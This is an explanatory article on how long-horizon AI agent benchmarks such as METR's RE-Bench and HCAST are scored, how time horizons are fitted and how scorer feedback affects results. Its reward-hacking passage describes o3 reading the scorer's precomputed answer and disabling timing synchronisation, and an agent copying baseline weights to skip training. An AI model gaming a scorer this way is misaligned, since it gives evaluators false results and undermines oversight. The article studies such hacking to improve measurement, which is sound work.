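# Feedback and scoring in long-horizon AI agent benchmarks

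## What is a long-horizon agent benchmark, and how is it scored?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a command line, to carry out a task over many steps. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, so that different systems can be compared. The tasks in a long-horizon agent benchmark take skilled people hours, days or weeks, and the agent works through each one alone. Many of the tasks come from software engineering and machine learning, where a program can often check the work.

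Benchmark results are used for more than ranking models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) notes that many leading AI developers have committed to basing their safeguards on measured capabilities. Most of the researchers who wrote it work at METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own. The paper also uses benchmark results to forecast when AI could do a month's worth of a software engineer's work.

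The length of a task can be measured in several ways. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long-horizon agents, counts the decisions or actions a task requires. METR uses the time a skilled person needs, and measures an agent's 50% time horizon in the same unit. That horizon is the length of task at which the agent is estimated to succeed half the time. *EdgeBench* (2026), a suite of 134 tasks from ByteDance's Seed team, reports both human effort (57.2 hours per task on average) and the time the agent gets (at least 12 hours). According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a "two-hour task" may take an agent well under two hours.

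An agent that works for twelve hours can learn how well it is doing along the way, if the benchmark's designer allows it. Otherwise similar benchmarks differ a good deal in how much of this feedback they provide, which affects both what an agent can achieve and what its score means.

### One task, from instructions to score

RE-Bench, a suite that METR released in 2024, includes a task called Optimize LLM Foundry. The agent receives a working script that finetunes a language model, meaning it trains an existing model a little further on new data. The agent must make the script faster while keeping the resulting weights, the numbers that make up the model, essentially unchanged.

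A language model only produces text, so the agent needs a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools, manages its memory and passes on its submissions. In METR's basic scaffold, according to Kwa and colleagues, the model writes a command, the scaffold executes it and returns the output or error message, and the model writes the next command. The loop ends when the model submits its work or reaches a usage limit. Other scaffolds do more at each step. For OpenAI's o1, METR used one in which the model drafts a plan, proposes six commands (three that follow the plan and three that ignore it) and grades each twice. The scaffold then executes the best one. The same model can complete longer tasks in a better scaffold, as Chen and colleagues stress, so a benchmark score measures the model and scaffold together.

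On the finetuning task, an agent might time the script, find a step that wastes a minute, remove it and time the script again. A run is one attempt at the task, from the instructions to the final submission.

A scorer then turns the agent's work into a score. In this task the scorer is a program. According to *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench Reward Hacking Results*, a post on the forum LessWrong, it measures the training time and compares the new weights with the baseline weights, allowing for small differences. Other benchmarks may use a test suite, a second model acting as judge, or a person.

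Judging whether that number is good requires a comparison with people. METR gets this human baseline by paying skilled professionals to attempt the same tasks. Kwa and colleagues counted a run on RE-Bench as a success if it reached the average score of people who had spent between seven and nine hours on the task. Because chance affects every run, METR currently does six independent runs per task, roughly a thousand in all. Reviewers then look for runs that got their score by cheating and decide how to re-score them.

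### What the agent can find out during a run

Feedback access is what the agent can learn from the scorer while it works, and how often. The feedback can range from nothing to the scorer's source code.

| What the agent sees | What comes back during the run | What the agent can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No output from the scorer before the final submission | Rely on checks it makes itself |
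| A format check | Whether the scorer can read the submission | Repair a broken file, without learning how good the work is |
| Pass or fail | One verdict on the whole submission | Stop once it has passed |
| A numerical score | A number for each version | Compare versions and keep the better one |
| The tests | The individual cases and expected results | Find which part fails and repair it |
| The scorer's code | The full scoring procedure | Work out exactly what counts towards the score, and what does not |

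An agent that sees nothing from the scorer can still get feedback from error messages when its programs crash and from tests it writes itself, but it can't know whether those tests agree with the scorer's. The rows of the table are also not strictly ordered. An agent may be able to read the scorer's code and still not know its own score, if the code runs on data that the agent cannot open.

How often an agent receives feedback matters as well as what the feedback contains. A pass-or-fail reply carries at most one bit of information, so twenty replies carry at most twenty bits. A score between 0 and 1 with three decimal places can carry about ten bits, since log₂ 1000 ≈ 10, and an agent that requests one every minute for eight hours gets 480 of them. These scores give the agent information about both the quality of its work and the particular test cases in the scorer.

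*EdgeBench* gives the agent both fast and slow feedback. The agent can run local tests, simulators or proof checkers in its own workspace as often as it likes. It can also submit its work to a separate judge program, which runs hidden cases and returns a score, a verdict or a diagnosis, depending on the task. Queues and cooldown periods slow these submissions, but the agent can keep working while it waits. The benchmark software also takes snapshots of the agent's work at fixed intervals and scores them with the same judge. It hides these results from the agent so that researchers can track its progress without giving it more feedback than the task allows.

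### Where the final score comes from

A designer also has to decide whether the same scorer will guide the agent and produce the final result. The agent can run or read a visible scorer while it works. A held-out scorer is used only after the run, and the agent cannot query it.

*How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of benchmarks for research agents, describes two that use hidden tests. MLE-bench consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a site for data-science contests. The agent trains a model on the data provided and submits predictions, which a program grades against hidden answers. In MLRC-Bench, the agent modifies existing research code and picks the version that performs best on a development set. That version is then evaluated on a hidden test.

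*OWE-Bench* (2026), an engineering benchmark, freezes the agent's submission, scores it on development cases and on hidden cases, and calls the difference the "deployment gap". A submission with 80 points on the development cases and 65 on the hidden ones has a gap of 15. The gap is a useful warning, but its cause is unclear from the scores alone, because the agent may have fitted its work too closely to the development cases or the hidden cases may be harder.

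A scorer can use hidden test cases without being held-out. The agent never sees the cases in *EdgeBench*'s judge, but it can submit to the judge repeatedly and read the replies, so the judge is a visible scorer as the term is used here. The ByteDance team argues that the judge guards against overfitting to the agent's local tests. That seems right, but the agent can still fit its work to the judge's replies.

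The last choice is between a binary score, which records only success or failure, and a continuous one, which gives credit for partial progress. Continuous scores need a common scale, because one task may measure seconds and another the error of a model. For its leaderboard, *OWE-Bench* converts a raw result r into

score = max(0, min(1, (r − b) / (c − b)))

where b is the baseline, the result at the starting point, and c is a ceiling, an estimate of the best result attainable with current technology. If the baseline is 40 and the ceiling 90, a result of 65 scores 0.5. Under a binary rule with a pass mark of 70, the same run scores 0. How much a given improvement is worth therefore depends on the ceiling, which is sometimes a matter of judgement. For six tasks it is an exact answer, such as every chess puzzle solved. Six more use estimated engineering limits, and another four add a margin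 to the best known result.

Binary scores are easier to interpret ("the agent did what a professional would have done"), but they discard information. When Kwa and colleagues converted RE-Bench results to success or failure, most of the partial progress that models were making at the time counted as zero. Capping scores can also make cheating harder to detect. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) reports that researchers could find cheating on RE-Bench by looking for implausibly high scores. That method failed on METR's other suite, HCAST, because no score can exceed 1 and a cheating run looks the same as an excellent one.

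### RE-Bench: open problems with a visible score

METR built RE-Bench to compare agents with human experts on machine-learning research. It has seven environments, each posing a problem that takes an expert about eight hours and has no natural finishing point. Scores are continuous, and in the talk *METR Updates & Research Directions*, METR's Beth Barnes described the environments as problems where "you're trying to make a number go up". Most have a twist to stop agents from reciting a standard solution. For example, one asks for a language model that fills in missing words without using division or exponentiation.

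RE-Bench gives agents close to the maximum access to feedback. METR writes that the model could see the entire scoring function on RE-Bench tasks. In the finetuning task, the agent can make a change, run the scorer, and keep or discard the change based on the result. The exception is the environment on scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and training. There the agent has to predict the best settings for a training run too large for it to carry out. Seeing a score before submitting would help reveal the answer, so the agent doesn't get one.

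The human scores come from 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts. METR told the experts to get the best score they could and allowed them to use AI tools, which may have raised their scores somewhat.

Whether agents or human experts scored higher depended on how much time they had. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* reports that the best agents scored four times as high as the experts with two hours per task. The experts were narrowly ahead at eight hours and scored twice as high as the agents at 32 hours. The agents of 2024 made quick early progress but gained little from extra time, while the experts kept improving.

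Zhang and colleagues explain that the 32-hour human result is the best of four separate eight-hour attempts. Taking the best of several attempts raises a score even if no single attempt gets any better. On MLE-bench, o1-preview reached the level of a Kaggle medal in 16.9% of attempts, and at least once in eight attempts 34.1% of the time. (If every attempt on every competition had the same independent 16.9% chance, eight attempts would give 1 − 0.831⁸, or about 77%. The real figure is much lower, presumably because the successes cluster in the easier competitions.) Picking the best attempt also requires a way to score them. A best-of-four result therefore shows what four attempts and a reliable scorer can achieve together, and most people who hand a piece of research to someone don't have both.

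That comparison is now out of date. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page, which draws on METR's published run logs, lists average success rates against the human pass mark, rising from 1% for o1-preview to 38% for GPT-5, 62% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 97% for Claude Opus 4.6. Because RE-Bench has seven tasks and the top score is so close to 100%, pass/fail scoring can no longer separate the strongest models.

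### HCAST: self-contained tasks with varied feedback

HCAST, which METR described in 2025, consists of tasks with a definite end. Kwa and colleagues used 97 of them, from 46 families of similar tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. The shortest take a person about a minute and the longest around 30 hours. One task, which takes a person nine minutes, is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. Another, which takes just under an hour, is to work out conversion rules from example files and write a script that converts data from one format to another.

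Each task comes with instructions, starting material such as code or documentation, and a program that scores the result between 0 and 1. Many of these programs return only 0 or 1. For the others, METR set a pass mark, the same target the human participants were trying to reach. Participants worked in the same environment as the agents and earned bonuses for succeeding and for being quick. METR used their times to set the length of 76 tasks, and its researchers estimated the length of the remaining 21.

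HCAST has no single rule on feedback, so the agent gets whatever the task's author provided. In the data-conversion task, it can try its script on the example files before it submits. Other tasks provide no way to check an answer or a score during the run, and Kwa and colleagues include this among 16 properties that make a task "messy", or more like ordinary work. A few tasks penalize the agent for gathering information, such as one that asks it to identify a hidden function and penalizes every probe. Usually the agent works from the instructions and its own checks, submits once, and cannot take back a submission it made too early.

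RE-Bench differs from the other suite in more than its visible scorer. Its tasks are also harder, and METR ran the two suites with different scaffolds, so any of these could explain a difference in how agents behave.

### Three ways a score can mislead

An agent can get a high score without doing good work through overfitting to the scorer, through reward hacking, or because the scorer omits part of what the task is for.

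Overfitting to the scorer means raising the score by fitting chance features of the scorer's data. If an agent builds 300 versions of an image classifier, scores them all on the same 500 images and submits the one with the highest score, part of that version's lead is luck with those images and disappears on new ones. This can happen even when every version is an honest attempt at the task.

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scorer or the environment instead of doing the intended work. METR asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast kernel, a small program for a graphics chip. o3's code searched the running scorer for the correct answer, which the scorer had already computed, and returned it. The code also disabled the synchronisation that the scorer needed to measure the real running time. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench Reward Hacking Results* points out a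 similar weakness in RE-Bench's finetuning task, where an agent can copy the baseline weights and skip the training, which is very fast and produces the correct weights.

A scorer can measure something real but miss part of what the task is for. An agent may fix a bug and pass every test, yet leave code too untidy for the project's maintainers to accept. METR's *Research Update* (2025) found that early-2025 agents attempting 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects often wrote working code that people could not use as it stood because of problems with test coverage, formatting or general quality. The tests are algorithmic scoring, in which a program decides. Holistic scoring, in which an expert judges whether the work is usable as it is, can catch what the program leaves out.

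These problems need different remedies. Fresh test data exposes overfitting but doesn't catch o3's kernel, because the scorer computes a correct answer for every new input and the kernel can find that answer too. Stopping the kernel requires repairing the scorer or moving the answer out of reach. Neither remedy helps with an omission, because the agent earned its score legitimately and the score would hold up on new data.

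It is sometimes unclear whether a run counts as reward hacking. One RE-Bench task forbids certain operations, but agents often use them anyway, and the scorer doesn't always detect it. METR could not tell whether the agents had learned to exploit this gap or had merely forgotten the rule, and left the task out of its count of reward hacking. Kwa and colleagues mention a similar problem with a request for a good small language model. If the scorer checks only accuracy, a model that takes a minute to produce each word can get full marks. Whether this is the designer's omission or the agent's hack depends on how the agent arrived at that model, which the score alone doesn't show.

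## How does scoring determine a time horizon?

METR's 50% time horizon summarizes all of an agent's scored runs as a single task length. Each run counts as a success or a failure, so scoring errors affect the result. The size of the effect depends on how long the mis-scored tasks are and how many other tasks of similar length the suite contains.

### Timing people and scoring agents

The original study by Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks, most of them from HCAST and RE-Bench. The other 66 were new, single-step tasks called Software Atomic Actions, which take a person between one and 30 seconds. One is to identify which of four files is a shell script. These short tasks let METR include models from before 2023, such as GPT-2, whose measured horizon was two seconds.

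METR sets the length of a task to the geometric mean of the times of the people who completed it. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long (√(1 × 4) = 2), while the ordinary average is 2.5 hours. METR (2026) estimated that using ordinary averages would make task times about 25% longer.

Failed human attempts don't count towards a task's length. Only 286 of 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench succeeded, so this rule discards almost half of the attempts. METR excludes failures on the grounds that people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. Still, someone who gives up after six hours has shown that the task can take more than six hours, so leaving such attempts out makes tasks look shorter than they are.

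A task's measured length also depends on who is timed doing it. Kwa and colleagues found that, on issues in METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. Agents did about as well as the contractors' times predicted. An eight-hour task is therefore one that takes a skilled person new to the project eight hours. In *Against the METR graph* (Transformer, 2026), Nathan Witkin objects that METR's sample of people was small and biased.

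In the original study, each agent attempted each task about eight times. METR converts continuous scores to success or failure using a pass mark based on human performance. If an agent's typical score rises from just below that mark to just above it, the agent can go from failing every run to passing every run, even though its work has barely improved.

An agent tends to pass or fail the same task consistently, so repeated runs add less information than their number suggests and are a poor substitute for more tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that all runs agreed for 83% of model-task pairs, whereas a logistic curve with independent runs would predict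 about 60%.

### Fitting the curve

Agents succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. METR summarises this decline with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% to near 0%:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time the task takes people, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β is how steeply the probability of success falls as t increases. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and the probability is 1/2. Each doubling of t lowers the log-odds of success, ln(P / (1 − P)), by β.

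For an agent with h = 8 hours and β = 0.6, a four-hour task is one doubling shorter than the horizon, so the chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^−0.6), or about 65%. A 16-hour task is one doubling longer, and the chance is about 35%. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, and ln 4 ≈ 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings below eight hours, so the 80% horizon is 8 / 2^2.31, or about 1.6 hours.

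| Time the task takes people | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 95% |
| 1 hour | 86% |
| 1.6 hours | 80% |
| 4 hours | 65% |
| 8 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 35% |
| 32 hours | 23% |

METR estimates h and β separately for each agent by finding the values that make the agent's actual successes and failures most probable. Tasks from larger families of similar tasks get less weight. Each task in a family of n has a weight of 1/√n, so sixteen similar tasks together count as much as four unrelated ones.

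Because the curve has only two parameters, the 80% horizon depends on an agent's results across tasks of all lengths. If an agent improves on very long tasks and stays the same on everything else, the fitted curve becomes flatter, and its 80% horizon can fall. METR acknowledges this in its January post and explains that the suite had too few tasks to support a curve with many more parameters.

In the last step, Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. The 50% horizon doubled every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter but doubled at nearly the same rate, every 204 days.

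METR calculates confidence intervals by randomly resampling the task families, tasks and runs thousands of times and recalculating the horizon each time. An unusually easy selection of tasks raises every model's horizon, so Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of the trend more than any one model's horizon.

### Where scoring errors enter

A hackable task turns failures into successes, and a test that rejects valid solutions does the reverse. Suppose that a scorer passes one in ten of the runs that should fail, at every task length. The agent in the example will then appear to succeed half the time on tasks of about 10.4 hours, where the true figure is 8. If the scorer instead rejects one in ten good runs, the 50% point drops to about 6.2 hours and the 80% point falls from 1.6 hours to about 43 minutes. The 80% point suffers more because most runs on short tasks are good, which gives the scorer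 more good runs to reject. (These figures come from reading the distorted success rates directly. A new logistic fit would give somewhat different ones.)

At higher reliability levels, even a small share of faulty tasks can determine the measured horizon. If 2% of tasks are broken, a perfect agent can't score above 98%, and its 99% horizon would be measured as zero. METR estimates in its January post that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far less than 1% of them mislabelled.

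Errors on easy tasks can lengthen a strong agent's estimated time horizon. The fitting procedure heavily penalises confident predictions that turn out wrong. A failure on a task where the curve predicts 99.9% success lowers the log-likelihood by −ln 0.001, or about 6.9, ten times as much as a failure where it predicts 50%. Flattening the whole curve reduces this penalty. For a strong agent, few tasks are long enough to constrain the other end of the curve, so a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. A curve that passes through about 65% at four hours reaches 50% at 8 hours if β is 0.6, but at 11.3 hours if β is 0.4.

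In a March post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) showed that better results on short tasks can lower a model's 50% time horizon. When METR replaced Claude Opus 4.6's results on all tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. By the same logic, a scorer that wrongly rejects good work on five-minute tasks can raise a strong model's headline 50% horizon.

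Until March 2026, METR's fitting program mistakenly penalized large values of β, which flattened the curves in much the same way. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

The main problem with long tasks is that there are so few. In *How to game the METR plot*, shash42 (2025) pointed out that only 14 tasks in the original suite took people between one and four hours, the range that mattered most for the leading models of 2025. HCAST's task descriptions are public, and many of the tasks in this range were cybersecurity contests. A developer could therefore increase its model's horizon by training on such contests, perhaps without meaning to.

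METR's March post gives an example of this sensitivity. When METR excluded the tasks with public statements and solutions, about 15% of the suite, the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most other models' horizons changed by 5% to 10%. Nearly all of the difference came from RE-Bench. On four of its tasks, Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 0% to 50% of runs, and Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100%.

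Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate because Opus 4.6 is generally strong at optimisation. If so, the model's long horizon reflects a real strength, but one that RE-Bench's open-ended optimisation problems especially reward. Most of these problems also show the agent its score, but that can't be the whole explanation, since success on the scaling-law task, which hides the score, rose from 25% to 86%.

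### The January 2026 revision

METR revised the suite in January 2026, partly to fix problems of this kind. *Time Horizon 1.1* reports that METR added 73 HCAST tasks and removed 15 tasks, which raised the total from 170 to 228, and altered 53. METR usually removed or altered a task because its description was confusing, it was easy to reward-hack, or its scoring function contained an error. METR changed its estimate of human completion time for 26 tasks.

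The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more increased from 14 to 31, which narrowed the uncertainty for strong models. The upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times its estimated horizon under the old suite to 2.3 times under the new one. But people had completed only five of the 31 long tasks under timed conditions, one fewer than before the revision, so the lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

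| Model | Original 50% horizon | Revised 50% horizon | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

Estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose, so progress since 2023 looked faster. The doubling time for that period dropped from 165 days to 131, even though the models hadn't changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and that the revised suite therefore measures a slightly different trend. METR repaired the scorers and added the new tasks at the same time, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the change came from the repairs. It also switched evaluation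 software, which had a relatively small effect.

The larger suite soon became too easy as well. In May 2026, METR published an early estimate for Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. No task in the suite is longer than 30 hours. An agent with a true horizon of 32 hours would pass at least half the tasks of every length in the suite, so METR would have to extrapolate to find where its success rate drops to 50%.

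Estimates were already very uncertain below that limit. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Opus 4.6 a time horizon of 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that the suite can barely distinguish between models at this level. METR has since published further evaluations, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026).

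### Uncertainty in the human times

METR's calculation treats the human time for each task as exact, although it often comes from a few attempts or an estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post from November, tests how much this matters by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through to the horizons and the doubling time.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less stable. Their confidence intervals widened by 14%, and accounting for failed human attempts increased the horizons by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler also considered a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people, which could arise if all of METR's participants were unusually slow. An error that size would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3, so a measured horizon of eight hours could really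 be anywhere from about 3.5 to 18 hours.

If an error multiplies all task lengths by the same factor, it multiplies all time horizons by that factor too. On a logarithmic plot, this moves every point up or down by the same distance, so the slope of the trend stays the same.

An error that grows with task length would change the slope. If measured lengths grew as the 1.1th power of the true ones, each true doubling of the horizon would appear as 1.1 doublings, and the measured doubling time would be about 9% too short. METR may have assigned stronger people to harder tasks, a plausible source of such an error that ErnestScribbler could not test. The lack of timed attempts on the longest tasks is another reason for concern.

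Kwa and colleagues encountered this type of error when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues from open-source software projects. The measured horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. Annotators had estimated the task lengths in SWE-bench Verified, and they underestimated the easiest tasks most. This made the weaker models' horizons too short, so improvement appeared faster than it was.

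Random noise in task lengths creates a different bias. METR's March post estimates that 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. Some tasks will be among the longest in the suite only because their lengths were overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. To estimate the effect, METR added extra noise to the task lengths, recorded how the horizons changed and extrapolated back to zero noise. This correction lowered the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. The correction is rough, and METR could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60% for the leading models.

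Counting failed attempts increases the horizons and correcting for noise lowers the longest ones, so the net error could be in either direction. A claim like "this model has a 12-hour horizon" needs an error margin of at least a factor of two, even if every run has the correct score.

### Does the logistic curve create the trend?

Some critics suspect that the steady exponential growth comes more from METR's method than from the models. shash42 argues that the horizon may add little information beyond a model's accuracy on the benchmark. METR's formula also turns steady gains in the log-odds of success into exponential growth in the horizon, because each gain of β in log-odds doubles the horizon. If β is 0.6 and models gain 0.6 in log-odds every seven months, their horizons will double every seven months.

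METR fits each model's curve separately, and as Nguyen and Fithian note, the fit doesn't use release dates. The formula therefore can't create the progress or make it steady. If new models were no better than old ones, the same procedure would produce a flat line.

As a more demanding test, METR's March post replaced the curve with at least ten alternatives, including curves that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks and methods that assume no particular shape. For Opus 4.6, the model most sensitive to the choice, reasonable methods gave 50% horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5. At one doubling every seven months, that equals about four months of progress. The rise from GPT-2's two seconds to 12 hours is more than 14 doublings, far too large for the choice of curve to explain.

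Nguyen and Fithian questioned the assumption that a task's difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take to complete it. They reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models using item-response theory, a statistical method from standardised testing that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each person together. In their main statistical model, the log-odds of success are α − βθ, where α is the AI model's ability, θ is the task's difficulty and β is how much each unit of difficulty lowers the log-odds. They predict θ from human time with a flexible curve called a spline, and allow tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty.

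The spline is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. A typical 30-minute task in the suite is therefore not much harder for AI models than a typical 2-minute one. Increasing a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 takes much less improvement than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold and look the same size on METR's plot.

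To check that the extra flexibility was justified, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly fitted their statistical models to four-fifths of the task families and predicted results on the rest. Their predictions beat a logistic baseline on all 12 measures. Much of the gain came from six AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. The curves nearly coincide for the strongest AI models, so the reanalysis changes the estimates for GPT-4-era models more than those for current ones.

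The study also supports part of shash42's argument. Nguyen and Fithian's ability scores α, rescaled to match METR's plot, agreed almost perfectly with METR's horizons (R² = 0.996), more closely than the horizons from the spline did. METR's horizons may therefore be better as a measure of general ability on these tasks than as literal lengths of time. They are still useful for comparing models, and the human times give the scale a meaning that a percentage score lacks.

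A time horizon makes sense only where the time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR found a low correlation between the two when it tried the method on video-understanding tasks, and doubted that a time horizon was a good measure for them.

The 80% horizons are more disputed. Moss (2026) argues in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that they are too long by roughly a factor of ten, because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty and the hard ones lower the success rate more than the easy ones raise it. This is hard to reconcile with METR's March comparisons. One alternative to the logistic curve in those comparisons, LOESS, tracks the success rate at each task length without assuming an overall shape, so it already averages over easy and hard tasks. For Opus 4.6, it gives an 80% horizon of a little over an hour,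 almost the same as the logistic curve does. The tenfold figure probably depends on how Moss's model treats the variation in difficulty.

Moss has a stronger case on the shape of the trend. Four different growth curves fit the data about equally well, so past results alone aren't enough to tell whether growth is exactly exponential or speeding up. The relation between human time and difficulty could also change on longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that it will stay close to a straight line beyond 30 hours, where the suite ends. Horizons could rise very quickly with little improvement in ability if difficulty levels off again as tasks get longer, or stall while models keep improving if difficulty climbs steeply.

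## How much does seeing the score help an agent?

Some tasks in METR's suite show the agent its score and others hide it. The two groups also differ in subject and difficulty, so comparing them can't show how much seeing the score helps. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested this directly by running the same agents on the same tasks with and without feedback. Feedback raised the success rate by about 16 percentage points on one benchmark but had no clear effect on three others.

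### Stopping and revising

An agent can use feedback to decide when to stop and what to change. Suppose an agent makes up to ten independent attempts at a problem, each with a 0.2 chance of success. If it learns after each attempt whether it has passed, it can stop at the first success. It fails only if all ten attempts fail, so its success rate is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, and it needs about 4.5 attempts on average.

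Without that signal, the ten attempts still contain two correct answers on average, but the agent doesn't know which they are. If it picks one at random, it succeeds 20% of the time, the same as with a single attempt. The attempts are equally good with or without the signal, so the whole rise from 20% to 89% comes from recognising a correct answer.

Agents can test their own work, so they rarely choose an answer blindly. For example, an agent's own test might pass 90% of its correct answers and 20% of its wrong ones. The agent would submit the first answer that passes, or its last answer if none passes.

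| Attempts allowed | Blind choice | Agent's own test | Pass-or-fail feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 20% | 39% | 49% |
| 10 | 20% | 52% | 89% |
| 100 | 20% | 53% | over 99.9% |

The agent's own test helps at first, but more attempts can't raise the success rate above 53%, because the agent stops at the first answer that passes and 47% of passing answers are wrong. Feedback from the real scorer therefore helps most when an agent's own checks are unreliable.

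Revising differs because it improves the next attempt. Suppose an agent has a 0.2 chance of success on its first attempt, and learning that its answer was wrong raises its chance on every later attempt to 0.3. The chance of at least one success would rise from 49% to 61% over three attempts, and from 89% to 97% over ten. The size of this benefit depends on how much the feedback reveals.

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning* (2024) tested whether a language model benefits from critiques of its wrong answers or just from knowing when to stop. The model proposed an answer to a reasoning or planning problem, received a critique if the answer was wrong, and tried again. Accuracy rose when a reliable program checked the answers. It rose just as much when the model received no critique and produced up to 15 or 25 fresh answers until the program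 accepted one, so the benefit came from stopping at a correct answer. When the model judged its own answers, performance generally fell, because it rejected correct answers and then ran out of attempts on worse ones. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and current agents may make better use of a critique.

*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) describes a small test of a similar question, in which a program accepted or rejected each change an agent made. Agents that saw the verdict and the underlying numbers reached an average final output of 113.0, compared with 110.0 for agents that saw only the verdict, and the ranges overlapped heavily. With three repetitions, the test could easily have missed a moderate benefit from seeing the numbers.

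Stopping can't help when every attempt counts towards the result. *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026) reports a test of this kind, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted each of eight robot tasks 20 times in a row and kept notes between attempts. Its average score over all the attempts was 84.4 when the notes included the official results and 77.8 when they didn't. On one task, installing a gear, the success rate was 65% with results and 25% without. Any benefit from seeing the results must have come from using them in later attempts, whether by repeating what had worked or by changing what hadn't. But hiding the results lowered the success rate on only four tasks, while raising it on three and making no difference on one.

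### The AI Security Institute's experiment

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. The team works at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI systems. It used five benchmarks:

- TerminalBench: 86 tasks on a computer's command line.
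- SWE-Bench Pro: 100 changes to real software projects.
- FrontierMath: 12 problems in advanced mathematics.
- HealthBench Hard: 100 medical conversations, graded against rubrics that physicians wrote.
- Humanity's Last Exam: 100 expert-level questions from many academic fields.

For the command-line, software and mathematics tasks, the agents could run code. They had to respond to the medical conversations and exam questions without tools. Each model attempted each task five times in each condition, for a total of nearly 24,000 runs.

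An agent could submit up to 999 times in one run. After each submission, it received a prompt to refine its answer or try a substantially different approach. In the no-feedback condition, the only other message was "Your answer has been saved". In the feedback condition, the agent also saw whether the submission was correct or, on HealthBench, how many of the possible points it had earned. A run with feedback ended at the first fully correct submission. Any other run continued until the agent used up its tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) or a second model classified three answers in a row as equivalent.

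A run counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct, even if the agent later replaced that answer with a wrong one. For HealthBench, McFadyen and colleagues used the highest score in the run. Under this rule the agent doesn't have to choose among its answers, so in the earlier example of ten attempts it would score 89% with or without feedback. The experiment therefore leaves out the benefit of recognising a correct answer and measures only how being told "incorrect" affects the rest of the search.

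A user who asks an agent for one answer doesn't benefit from this rule. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last submission in the no-feedback runs, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where agents often reached a good answer and then made it worse. SWE-Bench Pro was the exception, because agents that found a correct solution kept it. In a small pilot, having a language model pick the best submission recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

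The table shows how much the success rate rose from an agent's first submission to the end of the run, averaged over the six models. For HealthBench, success means scoring above the median of 0.38.

| Benchmark | Rise without feedback (points) | Rise with feedback (points) | Difference | Significant effect on final success? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 | 15.9 | Yes |
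| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 | 4.0 | No |
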